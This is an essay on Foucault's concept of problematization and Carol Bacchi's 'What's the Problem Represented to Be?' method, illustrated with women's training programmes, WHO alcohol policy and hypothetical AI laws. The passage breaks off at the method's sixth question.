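# Problematization and the "What's the Problem Represented to Be?" Analysis of AI Policy

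## How a policy can define the problem it claims to solve

Problematization is the process by which people come to treat something as a problem that calls for thought and a response, and also the historical result of that process. Michel Foucault, the French philosopher and historian, gave the term this meaning. Carol Bacchi, a policy scholar at the University of Adelaide, used the idea to build a method of policy analysis called "What's the Problem Represented to Be?" (WPR). An analyst starts with what a policy proposes to do and works back to the problem that the proposal implies. Researchers have applied WPR to policies as different as Norwegian services for the unemployed and free menstrual products in Helsinki's schools. Some have begun to apply it to artificial intelligence, where governments and companies keep producing rules and promises while experts still disagree about the main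 danger.

### Which comes first, the problem or the policy?

People ordinarily see policy as a response to a problem that already exists. Road deaths rise, the government lowers the speed limit, and if deaths then fall, the policy has worked. Bacchi and Goodwin (2016), in *Poststructural Policy Analysis*, describe this as the usual approach in policy scholarship, in which rational authorities make decisions to deal with known problems. Bacchi (2010), in *Foucault, Policy and Rule*, found the same assumption well outside government departments. The EU runs a problem-solving network for its member states called SOLVIT, and most Australian universities put problem-solving at the top of their lists of desired graduate attributes. She thinks the assumption is clearest in the movement for evidence-based policy, which makes sense because nobody can test which measure works best until people have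 agreed on what it should fix.

Bacchi works backward from what a policy proposes to the problem it implies. Her premise, in *Introducing the 'What's the Problem Represented to be?' approach* (2012), is that "what one proposes to do about something reveals what one thinks is problematic". A *proposal*, in her sense, is any statement of what should be done, such as a duty, a ban, a fund or a recommendation, and often a declared goal. The *problem representation* is the account of what is wrong that comes with the proposal. As Thomson notes in *policy as problematisation*, a policy text may contain only the solution and the steps for carrying it out, and still imply the problem. In one of Bacchi's cases, a government report that commits to "community cohesion" implies that the community lacks it.

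Her obesity example shows how this helps an analyst. If a government proposes an exercise regime for children, the implied problem is that children do not move enough. If it proposes to ban fast-food advertising during children's television, the implied problem is aggressive and perhaps unethical advertising. A newspaper would describe both as responses to "the obesity problem", but the first requires children to change and the second requires broadcasters and food companies to change. An official would also have to measure different things to find out whether each policy had worked.

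### Training programmes for women

Bacchi often uses the example of training programmes for women, who hold few positions of influence and few of the better-paid jobs. Proposing training as the solution implies that the problem is women's lack of training.

Training programmes for women present them as the people who need to change, and the nature of the workplace gets less discussion. In Bacchi's terms, the workplace, including its hiring practices, becomes a *silence*, something that a problem representation leaves out or treats as unproblematic. In the early 1990s she compared policies in six countries and found that "affirmative action" had very different meanings. Where people understood it as "special treatment" for the disadvantaged, reform tended to stop at measures like training and outreach, which help women compete under the existing rules. Where they understood it as social justice,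 they had grounds for changing the hiring and promotion policies themselves. Managers who send women on a course can therefore believe they have acted on inequality without anyone examining how the firm fills its senior posts.

The proposal also rests on *presuppositions*, assumptions it needs in order to make sense. The main one here is that human beings acquire "skills" and get on in life by acquiring more of them. Bacchi traces this to psychological theories of development that people in Western industrialized countries now take for granted.

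Bacchi sorts the consequences into three overlapping kinds. *Discursive effects* are effects on what people discuss and fail to discuss, such as the neglect of workplaces just mentioned. *Subjectification effects* are effects on how people see themselves and how others see them. For example, a woman whom the policy addresses as an untrained worker may come to blame herself for not having succeeded. *Lived effects* are effects on material life. Bacchi suggests that some women avoid training programmes because the programmes seem to mark them as inadequate or as getting special privileges, and that this limits how much can change. She presents all this as illustration and gives no figures for how many women react this way. She also allows that many may not believe the policy's description of them and may refuse the role.

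Bacchi's late collaborator Joan Eveline proposed renaming "women's disadvantage" as "men's advantage", as Mackinnon recalls in *From women's history to women's policy* (2012). The pay gap is the same size under either name, but under the second, men have to explain why they are entitled to the difference, and a training course for women looks like an odd response.

A proposal may reveal very little about what its author thinks. In the training example, an official may know that hiring is biased and fund training anyway because that is what her budget allows. Bacchi's premise invites this objection by referring to what "one thinks". Bacchi gives a better answer in *Why does WPR start from “proposals”?*, a recent entry on her website, where she says that the analysis concerns what people do, not what goes on in their heads. Whatever the official believes, the women get a course and the hiring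 panel carries on as before. On that reading the example still holds, but a WPR analysis can't serve as evidence of anyone's beliefs or motives.

### How strong a claim is this?

Bacchi is interested in assumptions that policy makers themselves have never examined, though she grants that politicians sometimes slant their description of an issue for advantage. She accepts that people live in bad conditions that somebody ought to do something about, but she objects to the word "problem" because she thinks it commits people to one interpretation of those conditions before anyone has examined it. She first called her method the "What's the Problem?" approach, then lengthened the name because some readers misread it as an instruction to find the real problem and devise the right solution.

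Her position has also hardened. In the 2010 paper she wrote that governments create "particular impressions" of what the problem is, which leaves room for one underlying problem and several ways of seeing it. By *Problem representations part II* (2018), she was ruling that out, arguing that a problem representation is neither an image of a real problem nor one of several competing interpretations of it. Instead, policies "constitute" problems, meaning they make them into problems of a particular sort. She describes this as a shift from a constructionist to a "performative/constitutive" perspective.

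In the training case, the modest version treats the policy as one way of describing women's position, which is separate from the policy. On the ambitious version, the programme changes women's position. Once there are budgets, enrolment lists and certificates, administrators use "woman who lacks training" as a category, and actual women fall into it. The category did not exist in that form before. Much of the practical use of WPR needs only the modest version, since an analyst can point out that a policy ignores hiring without any theory of how problems come to exist. The ambitious version is more interesting and much more contestable, and critics who suspect the method of denying reality object to this version.

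Bacchi answers the charge of relativism, the view that any account is as good as any other, by arguing that problem representations have different effects and that analysts can assess those effects. This helps, but it makes her defence depend on ordinary factual claims that could be false, such as the claim that training programmes put some women off.

### Foucault's terms

Foucault (1926–1984) held a chair in the history of systems of thought at the Collège de France in Paris and wrote histories of madness, medicine, prisons and sexuality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michel Foucault* (2003) presents his project as an inversion of Kant's search for what is necessary in things that seem contingent. Foucault asked what might be contingent in things that seem necessary. Bacchi came to his work from women's history and feminist politics. She wrote an early book on English-Canadian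 suffragists, introduced her method in *Women, Policy and Politics* (1999), and set it out as a numbered list of questions in *Analysing Policy* (2009).

Four of Foucault's words come up constantly in WPR work, and none of them has quite its everyday meaning.

*Discourse* here means a body of knowledge whose unstated rules limit what people in a given period can think and say about a subject, mostly without their noticing. Examples include psychiatry and, on a smaller scale, the psychology of skills behind the training programme.

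A *practice* is something people regularly do, together with the rules they follow and the reasons they give for it. *Why Study Problematizations?* (Bacchi, 2012) gives the examples of carrying a driver's licence, going to school and getting married. Foucault thought problematizations arise in practices, not only in people's minds, which is why WPR starts from proposals for action.

*Genealogy* is history that starts from a present arrangement and traces the accidents and struggles that led to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michel Foucault (1926–1984)* uses Foucault's own phrase for it, the "history of the present". It aims to show that things could have gone otherwise. A genealogy of training programmes might examine when employers began to attribute women's low pay to a shortage of skill, and what other explanations they had at the time.

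*Governmentality* covers the reasoning and techniques people use to govern conduct, inside and outside the state. Foucault defined government broadly, as the "conduct of conduct", and Bacchi and Goodwin take this to include any activity that aims to shape behaviour, including one's own. In this sense, Parliament governs, and so do a psychologist who designs a skills test and a woman who enrols in a course because she has decided she is at fault.

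### AI policy as material for the method

The breadth of that last definition matters for artificial intelligence because companies write many of the documents that govern it. Three terms recur in these documents and in arguments about them. *Frontier AI* is the policy category for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models in it change as developers train stronger ones. *Catastrophic risk* is the possibility of harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction, although statutes define it more narrowly. *Present harm* is harm that AI systems already do, such as discrimination by hiring tools, surveillance, fraud with cloned voices, and the exploitation of workers who label training data.

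The documents vary in who writes them and in the consequences of ignoring them. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act impose duties and penalties. In summit declarations, such as the one issued at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments record a shared concern and promise cooperation. In a company safety framework, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Voluntary accords are promises that companies make, usually alongside a government, and that no court will enforce. Open letters come from people with no power to impose anything. The best known, from March 2023, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

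Bacchi treats legislation and policy pronouncements as the most obvious starting points for WPR, but she also accepts other texts. She has commented favourably on a study of the Helsinki scheme that included online public debates, reasoning that such debates work to some extent as guides to action. By that standard, a company's safety framework certainly qualifies. A passage can also count as a proposal without using the word "should". In *Governing AI*, Bacchi discusses a study that quotes a 2020 EU White Paper on the gains AI can bring to European industry and citizens' well-being. She remarks that such a passage could count as a proposal, since it promotes a vision of what needs to be done.

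The analyst has a great deal of choice over which texts to examine. Bacchi conceded in 2009 that choosing which policies to examine is already an act of interpretation, and with AI that choice can nearly determine the result. An analyst who reads only open letters about extinction will find a different problem from one who reads only employment law.

Two hypothetical bills show how WPR could apply to AI policy, though the reading here is not drawn from a published study. One bill requires developers of the largest AI models to test, before release, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The other requires employers to tell job applicants when software has rejected them and to give them a way to appeal. A minister could describe either bill as "tackling the risks of AI", but a WPR reading like the one for obesity would find that they imply different problems. The testing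 bill implies that the problem is the harm someone could do with a powerful model, and that the place to address it is the developer's laboratory. The appeals bill implies that the problem is what employers already do with ordinary software to people who have little recourse.

This raises two questions. The first is which problems AI laws, declarations and company promises imply, who has to change under them, and what they leave unexamined. The second is what this kind of analysis can tell us about the risks themselves. If an analyst shows that the testing bill rests on a narrow idea of where danger comes from, has she learned anything about whether a model could help someone make a weapon? In the case of women's training, the policy and the problem are hard to separate because the programme is part of what makes people "untrained". What a model can do for a would-be poisoner seems to be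 a different sort of fact, and it is not obvious how the ambitious version of Bacchi's account applies to it.

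## Foucault's history of problematizations

Bacchi's claim that policies "constitute" problems goes back to a few remarks that Foucault made in the last two years of his life, though his wording is more guarded than hers. Some are in the introduction to *The Use of Pleasure* (1985), the second volume of his history of sexuality. Others come at the end of the six lectures on truth-telling that he gave at Berkeley in the autumn of 1983, published as *Fearless Speech*. The rest are in two interviews he gave shortly before his death in June 1984, one with the anthropologist Paul Rabinow, in *Ethics* (1997), and one with François Ewald, in *Politics, Philosophy, Culture* (1988). He told Ewald that the notion of problematization was common to all his work since his history of madness, but that he had never properly isolated it.

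### What a problematization is

In the Ewald interview Foucault defined problematization as the whole set of practices, in speech and outside it, that "introduces something into the play of true and false" and makes it an object for thought, whether as moral reflection, science or political analysis. Women's training courses can illustrate this, though the example isn't his. Managers have always been able to think that a woman would be bad at a job. Once employers use skills tests, she can score 40 per cent on one, a psychologist can dispute the score, and a ministry can set a target for raising it. Statements about her skill can then be true or false in a way that experts argue over, which requires tests, offices and money as well as words.

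In defining problematization, Foucault said that it does not represent an object that already existed, and that it is not "the creation by discourse of an object that doesn't exist". The first point contradicts the ordinary picture of policy that Bacchi also rejects. The second answers readers who took him to mean that madness and crime consist of talk. He told Ewald that people who said truth did not exist for him were "being simplistic".

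At Berkeley, Foucault described a problematization as an "answer" to a concrete situation that is real. Definite people give the answer, although after enough repetition it may become so general that it seems to have no author. It is also a creation, in the limited sense that no one could have inferred it from the situation alone. Looking back, a historian can still understand why this answer appeared as a reply to some particular aspect of the world.

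That is a loose kind of explanation. If a situation never determines the response to it, the historian can't prove the link between them by describing the situation more fully. She has to find texts in which people name the difficulty they are responding to, or find another place with much the same difficulty where nobody raised the question. Foucault mostly offers the first kind of evidence.

Foucault also left unclear how much he accepted as real. He said that in each of his cases "some real existent in the world" was the target of regulation, but in the same passage he declined to say that what doctors call schizophrenia corresponds to something real. The two remarks fit together if he was talking about grouping. He wanted to know how people had come to treat very different things as "mental illness", and why they had classed some behaviour as madness while ignoring similar behaviour.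 On this reading, the distress and strange conduct are real, and the grouping has a history. A grouping with a history may still be a good one, and the passage leaves open the possibility that a biologist will one day find a common cause behind some of what doctors grouped together. Applying the concept to AI risk requires the same distinction between the thing and the grouping.

### From difficulty to question

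Foucault called his subject the history of thought, using "thought" narrowly to mean the ability to step back from what one is doing and question its meaning, conditions and goals. He thought of this as a kind of freedom. He distinguished the history of thought from the history of ideas, which follows a concept from its birth onward. He said at Berkeley that the history of thought follows how people become anxious about something, such as madness, crime, themselves or truth.

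He took Rabinow through the sequence. People carry on some practice, such as punishing offenders or looking after the mad, without much reflection. Social, economic or political processes then make the practice uncertain or surround it with difficulties. These processes only prompt. They can go on for a very long time before anyone gives them serious thought. When somebody does, the work consists in turning a set of obstacles into a question, and so fixing what any answer has to respond to. Several answers usually follow, sometimes contradictory ones. The historian arrives last and works back from the answers to the form of questioning that made all of them possible. (Bacchi's procedure is a smaller version of this last step, with a single policy in place of Foucault's set of rival answers.)

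Foucault gave Rabinow little more than names as examples: William Tuke, who founded a Quaker retreat for the mad in York, and Philippe Pinel, a physician in the Paris hospitals; the penal reformers of the later eighteenth century; and the Hellenistic schools of philosophy on sexual ethics. The Berkeley lectures, on *parrhesia*, the Greek word for frank truth-telling, contain a case that is easier to check. Ancient writers on the care of the soul believed that self-love blinds people to their own faults, so everyone needs someone else to point them out. But a clever flatterer can imitate frankness, which raises the problem of how to recognize a real truth-teller.

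Plutarch advised looking for a friend and checking that his words match his conduct and that his tastes stay the same from year to year. The physician Galen, writing in the second century, wanted a man whom one neither loves nor hates. This man should be old enough, well regarded and at least as rich as the person he advises, since a poor man has a reason to flatter. Galen also suggested testing him, and being suspicious if he starts with congratulations. The Cynics, Foucault adds, would have found it ridiculous to look for wisdom in a man who was comfortable with his money. They disagree about friendship and wealth but share the worry behind the advice, and Foucault says outright that Galen faces the same problem as Plutarch.

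Foucault concluded that any new solution a reformer adds will arise from the current problematization and alter only some of its postulates. A better test for flatterers, for instance, would leave in place the idea that people need an outsider's help to know themselves.

But opponents do not always share a question, and Foucault gave no rule for telling when they do. His own earlier work shows why one is needed. In the summaries of his 1978 and 1979 lecture courses, also in *Ethics*, he compared liberalism with the German "science of police", an eighteenth-century theory of how a state should look after order and welfare. Writers on police assumed that one always governs too little, and liberals suspected that one always governs too much. Foucault says the liberals were changing the question, from how to govern as much as possible at the least cost to why anyone must govern at all, rather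 than giving an opposed answer to the same one. He treated the debate over population size in the same way. The mercantilists had wanted more people. The physiocrats, a group of eighteenth-century French economists, treated population as a variable that depends on taxes, circulation and the distribution of profit, rather than simply wanting fewer people. On their view, a ruler could not manage population by regulation alone.

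He gave those courses some years before he defined the term, so this is not a contradiction. But historians still have to decide whether they have found two answers to the same question or two different questions. One rough sign is whether the parties would accept the same evidence. Plutarch and Galen could have argued usefully about whether a particular adviser was a flatterer. But a police official and a liberal could have agreed on the exact number of regulations in force without coming any closer to settling their disagreement.

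### Sexual conduct in ancient Greece

Foucault developed the method most fully in his work on the sexual ethics of Greece in the fifth and fourth centuries BC. He had originally planned to start in the sixteenth century and trace knowledge about sexuality up to the nineteenth. But he got stuck on the prior question of why people had made sexuality into a moral experience at all, and went back first to the early Christians and then to the Greeks.

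Foucault found that moralists often worried most about conduct their society allowed. Philosophers wrote hardly anything about the rule that a married woman could have no sexual relations outside her marriage. Their most rigorous ideas about self-control, abstinence and attachment without sex concerned free men's love for boys, which was permitted within certain bounds. Foucault concluded that prohibition does not explain the forms that problematization takes.

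In the sequence Foucault gave Rabinow, the practice is the sexual life of free men, which custom left largely to their discretion. The difficulty shows most clearly with boys. A youth from a free family might one day be a citizen, so it mattered whether he took the active or passive role and what reputation he acquired. The moralists turned such difficulties into a question about mastery. They saw sexual activity as a violent force and asked how a man could control it well enough to be fit to rule himself and others.

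The Greeks considered sexual conduct separately in three areas: a man's body and health, his wife and household, and boys. They had no general category of "sexuality" that covered all three. They gave hundreds of details about the seasons, the hours of the day, rest and exercise, and they cared about the intensity and frequency of sexual activity. They drew up no catalogues of permitted and forbidden acts, and took little theoretical interest in whom or what a man desired. Later schools offered different solutions to the difficulties of this traditional ethics. The Stoics, for example, favoured marriage and mutual fidelity.

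The contrast between wives and boys is the best evidence in the study, because it compares two areas and rules out the simplest explanation. Its weakness is that free men wrote these texts for other free men and naturally discussed the choices open to them. Wives may have thought a great deal about the rule of fidelity, but almost nothing they wrote on the subject survives. Foucault accepted part of this criticism. He said that the ethics concerned only men, since those who must obey others had no need for self-mastery in this sense, and that it would be "ridiculous" to treat the philosophers' views as the general practice of Greeks and Romans. The case can support a claim only about what troubled a small literate group.

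In *The Use of Pleasure*, Foucault's account of the change that came with Christianity is more interesting than his overall conclusion, which the reviewer for the Los Angeles Times (1985) found not very startling because it amounts to saying that the Greeks believed in moderation. Foucault separates four things that a moral code can leave open: which part of conduct people worry about, why they feel bound to do anything about it, what work they do on themselves, and what sort of person they hope to become. The Greek moralists worried about acts and their intensity, wanted to give their lives a beautiful form, practised self-control, and hoped for self-mastery. Early Christians worried about desire, thought in terms of law, examined themselves to decipher what they wanted, and aimed at renouncing the self. They also applied all of this to women as much as to men.

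Some rules of sexual conduct barely changed between pagan antiquity and Christianity. A Stoic and a bishop could both tell a husband to be faithful, but on Foucault's account they would have been addressing different problems. The same rule can therefore belong to two different problematizations, and contradictory rules can belong to the same one. Anyone who sorts policies by what they require will miss both possibilities.

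### Madness and punishment, reread

Once he had the term "problematization," Foucault applied it to his earlier books. In his history of madness, he said, he had asked how and why people at a given moment problematized madness through a certain institutional practice and a certain body of knowledge. *Discipline and Punish* is about how people's thinking about the relation between crime and punishment changed in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. It is not a history of the prison as an institution, which would have required different research. He told Rabinow that each study stressed one of three elements while keeping the other two in view: the making of a field of knowledge for madness, political intervention for crime, and a person's relation to himself for sexuality. Psychiatry shows how these elements interact, since it could not have become a science without certain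 political structures and moral attitudes, and once established it changed both.

Foucault's later description of his work as a history of problematizations involves some hindsight. He admitted as much when he remarked that the most general things appear last, and the description makes a career that included at least one abandoned plan look very continuous. The Foucault scholar Colin Gordon has warned against reading the last works as final answers, because Foucault may have been preparing tools for work he did not live to do.

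Foucault once objected to a summary of his work that reduced the whole experience of madness in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries to confinement. He said his book rests on at least two experiences of madness in that period, confinement and a medical practice with a much longer history. An analyst who looks for a single problematization of an age is likely to find one, because she has decided in advance to leave the others out.

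### Critique or description

In seminars, "to problematize" often means little more than to complicate. This loose usage hides a serious disagreement about whether a problematization is something scholars study or something they do.

In *Genealogy as Critique* (2013), the philosopher Colin Koopman argues that a problematization is both "a nominal object of inquiry", a thing in the past for the historian to find, and "an act of critical inquiry", which she directs at her own present. He reads Foucault's genealogies as critical histories of problematizations, which show how a problem that people still live with became possible. He thinks they neither discredit their subject, as Nietzsche's history of Christian morality does, nor try to strengthen our attachment to it, as Bernard Williams's story about the origins of truthfulness does.

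Critics have long accused genealogists of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a belief because it has a disreputable origin. A historian who only wants to know what made a question possible avoids this mistake. But if the resulting history neither discredits nor supports anything, one may ask what makes it critical. The best reply available to Koopman is that people are freer once they can see the question they have been answering. This reply works well if they had not noticed the question before.

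Clive Barnett, a geographer, doubts that people are usually so unaware. In *On Problematization* he argues that the concept serves descriptive inquiry better than critique. He notes that Foucault mostly used the word for his object of study. Scholars who turn it into a method for unsettling assumptions (Barnett's notes put Bacchi among those who combine the two senses) tend to assume that power works by making arrangements look natural, and that revealing the history of these arrangements will loosen their hold. Barnett draws instead on the American pragmatist John Dewey, who saw habit as alert and thoughtful, a practised way of handling situations that are always somewhat difficult. On this view, a problematization intensifies trouble that people already have, and the researcher's task is to work out what is at stake for them and why it matters to them so much. Barnett also objects that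 critics apply the concept to single episodes of governing, whereas Foucault's problematizations run for centuries.

Barnett's reading of Foucault doesn't quite succeed, because Foucault repeatedly described practices as "familiar" and "silent" before thought reached them. Barnett acknowledges this and proposes to "interrupt Foucault's own train of thought" at that point, which is reasonable for a theorist but hardly defends an interpretation. Foucault described the procedure to Rabinow as "a movement of critical analysis". In another late interview he said that an intellectual's work is to question what people take as self-evident and to "disturb people's mental habits". Michael Schwartz, in *Critical reproblemization*, reads the concept as a reworking of Heidegger's account of equipment that fails, which also begins with smooth routine and then an interruption, as when a carpenter notices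 his hammer because it no longer works.

Barnett's proposal is more persuasive as advice to someone studying policy. The Greek moralists were already arguing about the love of boys, so they didn't need anyone to show them it was a problem. When the parties openly disagree about what the problem is, as they do over AI, they learn very little from being told that it could have been defined differently. They might learn more from a description of an assumption that both sides share, like the one Plutarch and Galen shared. Koopman could call that critique and Barnett could call it description, and the research would be much the same, but they would still differ about when it has succeeded. Koopman needs it to open up another way of thinking, while Barnett would be content if it made clear why the trouble matters to the people in it and what they would have to give up to change.

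### What such a history owes to historians

In his 1994 essay on problematization as a mode of reading history, the sociologist Robert Castel argued that a writer may choose materials in light of a present question and rearrange them under new categories, but must not get wrong what professional historians have established. This standard is strict and, it seems to me, hard to reject.

Foucault sometimes spoke as if he were exempt from historians' rules of evidence. He described his books as "studies of history and not those of a historian", and said that he was neither a Hellenist nor a Latinist, though he had gone back to both languages to ask questions that specialists could recognize. But he told Ewald that the volumes on antiquity were certainly the work of a historian, though they belonged to the history of thought. That qualification changes the subject matter, and some classicists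 accepted it. The review article *Sexual Ethics and Technologies of the Self in Classical Greece* presents *The Use of Pleasure* as not primarily a history of sexual theories and practices. A history of thought is still subject to the same rules of evidence, however. Foucault's argument about wives and boys depends on a claim about what ancient philosophers wrote, and a few overlooked treatises on wifely fidelity would damage it badly.

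Choosing materials by a present question also risks finding one's own concerns in every period. Foucault ran this risk because he started from modern sexuality and worked backward, but to his credit he resisted it at an important point. When interviewers asked whether the Greeks might have had a theory of the subject that Christianity lost, he replied that no Greek thinker had looked for one, and that he would not reconstruct an experience where nobody had formulated it.

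### Where the norms come from

The philosopher Todd May, reviewing Koopman's book, raised the question of norms. Even if a genealogy shows accurately how a problem took shape, someone who wants to call the result bad, or to change it, needs a standard, and the history does not seem to contain one. Koopman uses genealogy to diagnose problems and a second kind of work, drawn from pragmatism and critical theory, for reconstruction. This is sensible, but it concedes May's point, because everything normative happens in the second part.

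Showing that a practice is historically contingent does not by itself settle whether it should continue. In his 1978 course summary, Foucault connected public health to states that wanted large, healthy populations as a source of strength and wealth. Public health was no more inevitable than the asylum, yet no one concludes from its history that officials should stop reducing infant mortality or preventing epidemics. Readers who draw that kind of conclusion from the history of the asylum are applying a standard they already held.

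Foucault said that an intellectual has no business telling other people what they must do, and asked, "By what right would he do so?" He called it "catastrophic" to search for a form of morality that everybody would accept and be obliged to submit to. He told Rabinow that he did not write on behalf of an existing "we". If a community of action formed, it would result from asking the question in new terms, and it would be temporary.

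Foucault's approach is defensible, but it isn't free of norms. He defined thought as freedom and plainly wanted more of it, and anyone who spends years studying asylums and prisons already has some idea of where things have gone wrong. Bacchi is more open about her norms, because she asks analysts to assess effects, and to do that they have to say what they count as harm.

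## The seven questions of Bacchi's method

Foucault needed archives and several centuries of texts to get from a set of rival answers back to the question behind them. Bacchi's list of questions lets a researcher try something similar with a single policy. Bacchi (2012), in *Introducing the 'What's the Problem Represented to be?' approach*, sets out six questions, which amount to the following:

1. What does a given policy or proposal imply that the problem is?
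2. Which assumptions does that problem representation rest on?
3. What history lies behind it?
4. What does it leave "unproblematic"? Where are the silences, and could people think about the problem differently?
5. What effects does it have?
6. How and where have people "produced, disseminated and defended" it, and how have they questioned or replaced it, or how could they?

In 2012, the list was followed by an unnumbered instruction to apply it to "your own problem representations". That instruction is now the seventh item.

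A researcher can go through the questions in order or use each one where it helps. Bacchi (2015), in *Problematizations in Alcohol Policy*, used the second approach to analyze the alcohol policy of the World Health Organization (WHO). She marks most passages with the question they answer, so readers can easily put them back in order. The article shows both what the method can do and where it goes wrong.

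### Finding the implied problem (Question 1)

The WHO's 2010 global strategy on the harmful use of alcohol recommends many measures. Bacchi selects limits on the number of outlets and their opening hours, and higher prices. She notes that she could have chosen others, depending on the aims of the research. The choice matters because the strategy also targets people who engage in "harmful drinking", and an analyst who started there would have found that it represents certain drinkers as a problem before finding that it also represents shops as one.

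The WHO defines alcohol policy as measures to minimize the "health and social harms" of drinking, so Bacchi's first answer to Question 1, that the problem is health and social harms, only repeats the definition. She therefore asks the question again about the harms themselves. Fewer outlets, shorter hours and higher prices all make alcohol harder to get, so these measures represent the problem as availability.

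Bacchi calls this nesting, meaning that one problem representation contains concepts that need the same analysis. Another case in the article concerns stress at work. Some WHO researchers accept that stressful workplaces are associated with heavier drinking. Although this link suggests that the workplace is the problem, one of them, Peter Anderson, recommends counselling, peer referral, team-building and stress-management training. These measures aim to change the employee and leave the job as it was.

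In *A critical explanation of uses of Carol Bacchi's WPR approach*, Rönnblom and Edwards (2025) report from their teaching, supervising and reviewing that many users of WPR stop at the problem a text states. For example, a gender equality policy may criticize male privilege in its preamble while nearly all its measures aim to "fix" women. A novice lists male privilege among the problem representations, although no measure addresses it. Rönnblom and Edwards suspect that analysts do this to be fair to the policy makers' intentions. I would still record the preamble, because the gap between a stated problem and the measures that follow is often worth knowing about.

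### Presuppositions (Question 2)

Here the analyst looks for assumptions that the problem representation needs in order to make sense. She can test an assumption by setting it aside and asking whether the proposal is still intelligible.

Bacchi finds that controls on availability presuppose a person who drinks more when more alcohol is on sale. These controls do depend on that assumption, since closing shops early would be pointless if nobody drank less as a result. She goes further and argues that, because public health writing rarely counts pleasure as a reason to drink, this person seems to lack the willpower to resist the alcohol on offer or the strength of character to ignore friends. Absenteeism, often listed among alcohol's social harms, then becomes a weakness of the individual worker.

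I don't think limits on alcohol sales have to assume that drinkers lack willpower. People buy less of most things when the price goes up or the nearest shop closes, and we don't conclude from this that they lack self-control. Bacchi reports that supporters say buying alcohol takes more time and money under the limits, but the choice is still the consumer's. A drinker with perfect self-control would respond to that too. Bacchi's argument that the limits assume weak will depends on her point about pleasure, which is about public health writing in general and has little to do with opening hours.

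Her other finding about absenteeism is stronger. Anyone who lists missed shifts as a harm is counting lost work as a loss, and Bacchi traces this view to the ideas of productivity and "human capital", in which people are economic assets. The WHO's European office makes the link itself when it warns that alcohol diminishes "our human capital".

Analysts often read too much into a policy when answering the question about its underlying assumptions. An analyst who already dislikes a policy can usually find an unattractive assumption associated with it, but has to show that the policy depends on that assumption.

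### Where the representation came from (Question 3)

For the third question, the analyst writes at least a short genealogy of the categories the policy uses. Bacchi, for example, asks how "alcohol problems" became a category.

In the 1950s and 1960s, experts mostly spoke of alcoholism, an illness that certain people had. Sociologists and social workers objected that the effects of drinking spread much more widely. A 1977 WHO report called these effects "alcohol-related disabilities". Griffith Edwards, one of its editors, later attributed the wording to an accident of the WHO's history, since "disability" happened to be the organization's preferred term for the social burden of disease. By 1980 the WHO had switched to "problems".

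The new word suited several groups. Psychiatrists could keep "alcohol dependence" as a separate condition, while social scientists studied everything else. The US National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism wanted health insurance to cover alcoholism, and one historian argues that it also needed a wide range of problems to justify its budget. Epidemiologists gained something they could count, which was useful because sales figures miss alcohol that people smuggle, brew at home or carry across borders.

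Bacchi adds that she means only that the category has a history, not that anyone acted improperly. This reading is right, because even if an agency wants a wide category for budget reasons, the drink-driving deaths counted in it still happened.

Researchers often skip the genealogy question because it takes so long. In *The WPR approach*, a keynote lecture at Karlstad University in Sweden, Bacchi (2022) recalls that her 2009 book allowed them to bypass some questions and named this as one they might wish to avoid. She now thinks it holds the others together. She says researchers who can't produce a full history should at least have a "genealogical sensibility", the habit of assuming that everything has a history. Without it, she warns, they may treat a present policy as merely repeating something older.

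A short genealogy also depends on other people's research. Bacchi acknowledges that hers relies heavily on accounts by participants such as Edwards, so the story of the accidental wording is largely one man's recollection from thirty years later.

### Silences (Question 4)

The fourth question is what the problem representation leaves unquestioned, and whether anyone could think about the matter differently. The main silence Bacchi identifies is working conditions. She takes this point from the sociologist Harry Levine, who asked in 1984 why experts linked some problems to alcohol but not to poverty, inadequate sanitation, slums, war or oppressive jobs. When poverty appears in the WHO's lists, it is often as a result of drinking.

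Bacchi's best evidence is a 2009 report from the WHO's European office. Under "What we know", it states that structural factors at work can influence the risk of harm from alcohol, but under "What we do not know", it states that nobody has studied the effect of changing those factors. She therefore doesn't have to infer this gap.

Every document leaves out almost everything, so an analyst needs a reason to think that a particular omission matters. In an alcohol policy that regulates shop opening hours, the omission of working conditions matters because there is evidence that they affect how much people drink. The omission of war is harder to connect with the policy. In *WPR as a group exercise*, a January 2026 entry on her website, Bacchi suggests reading the critical literature on a topic and comparing how the same "problem" is represented in different contexts. Comparison helps because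 it shows that someone elsewhere did consider what the document omits.

The analyst also has to check that the text really is silent on the issue. The discussion in the WHO's 2004 report on alcohol policy ends by saying that better access to jobs, health care, education and housing has reduced alcohol-related problems. Bacchi calls this little more than a token remark, given its place at the end. She may be right, but that would mean the report gives social conditions too little weight, which is a weaker claim than that it ignores them.

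Bacchi gives less of an answer to the second half of the question, on thinking differently. She discusses "symptom theory", a radical view in Sweden around 1970 that alcohol problems were symptoms of a society's shortcomings. She finds it useful for exposing what others leave out, but she doesn't adopt it because it still takes the existence of "alcohol problems" for granted and only explains them in another way. A reader looking for a different alcohol policy would find little in the article beyond questions about the category.

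### Effects (Question 5)

All three kinds of effect (discursive, subjectification and lived) appear in the alcohol article. When experts blame absence from work on drink, they have less room to discuss industrial relations, which is a discursive effect. Pricing has a lived effect, since a higher price may make alcohol unaffordable for people with less money.

The subjectification effects are more complicated. Availability controls treat people as lacking self-discipline, at least on Bacchi's reading. But the World Health Assembly, the WHO's decision-making body, also said in a 2005 resolution that individuals should be able to make "positive, life-changing decisions" about alcohol for themselves. So the same policy treats the same drinker both as someone who can't be trusted with alcohol and as someone who can manage her own risks sensibly. I find this the most interesting result in the article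 because a reader of either document alone would miss it.

Bacchi also says that identifying "problem drinkers" or "vulnerable groups" has "possibly devastating" effects on the people concerned. She cites another author for this and gives no figures. In the 2022 lecture she says that effects are not outcomes, that she does not treat them as causal or measurable results, and that "implications" is a better word. That may suit the discursive effects, but the claim about prices and poorer drinkers is plainly causal, and an economist could measure it.

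Analysts go wrong here when they treat possible effects as actual ones. Many also count effects on only one side. Bacchi's article reports the public health argument that less availability means less harm, but never weighs the violence or illness that more expensive alcohol might prevent against the burdens she describes. Without that comparison, her reader can't tell whether the policy does more harm than good.

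### Authority and dispute (Question 6)

Question 6 concerns what keeps a problem representation going and who disputes it. The analyst looks at the institutions that produce and repeat it and the evidence they rely on.

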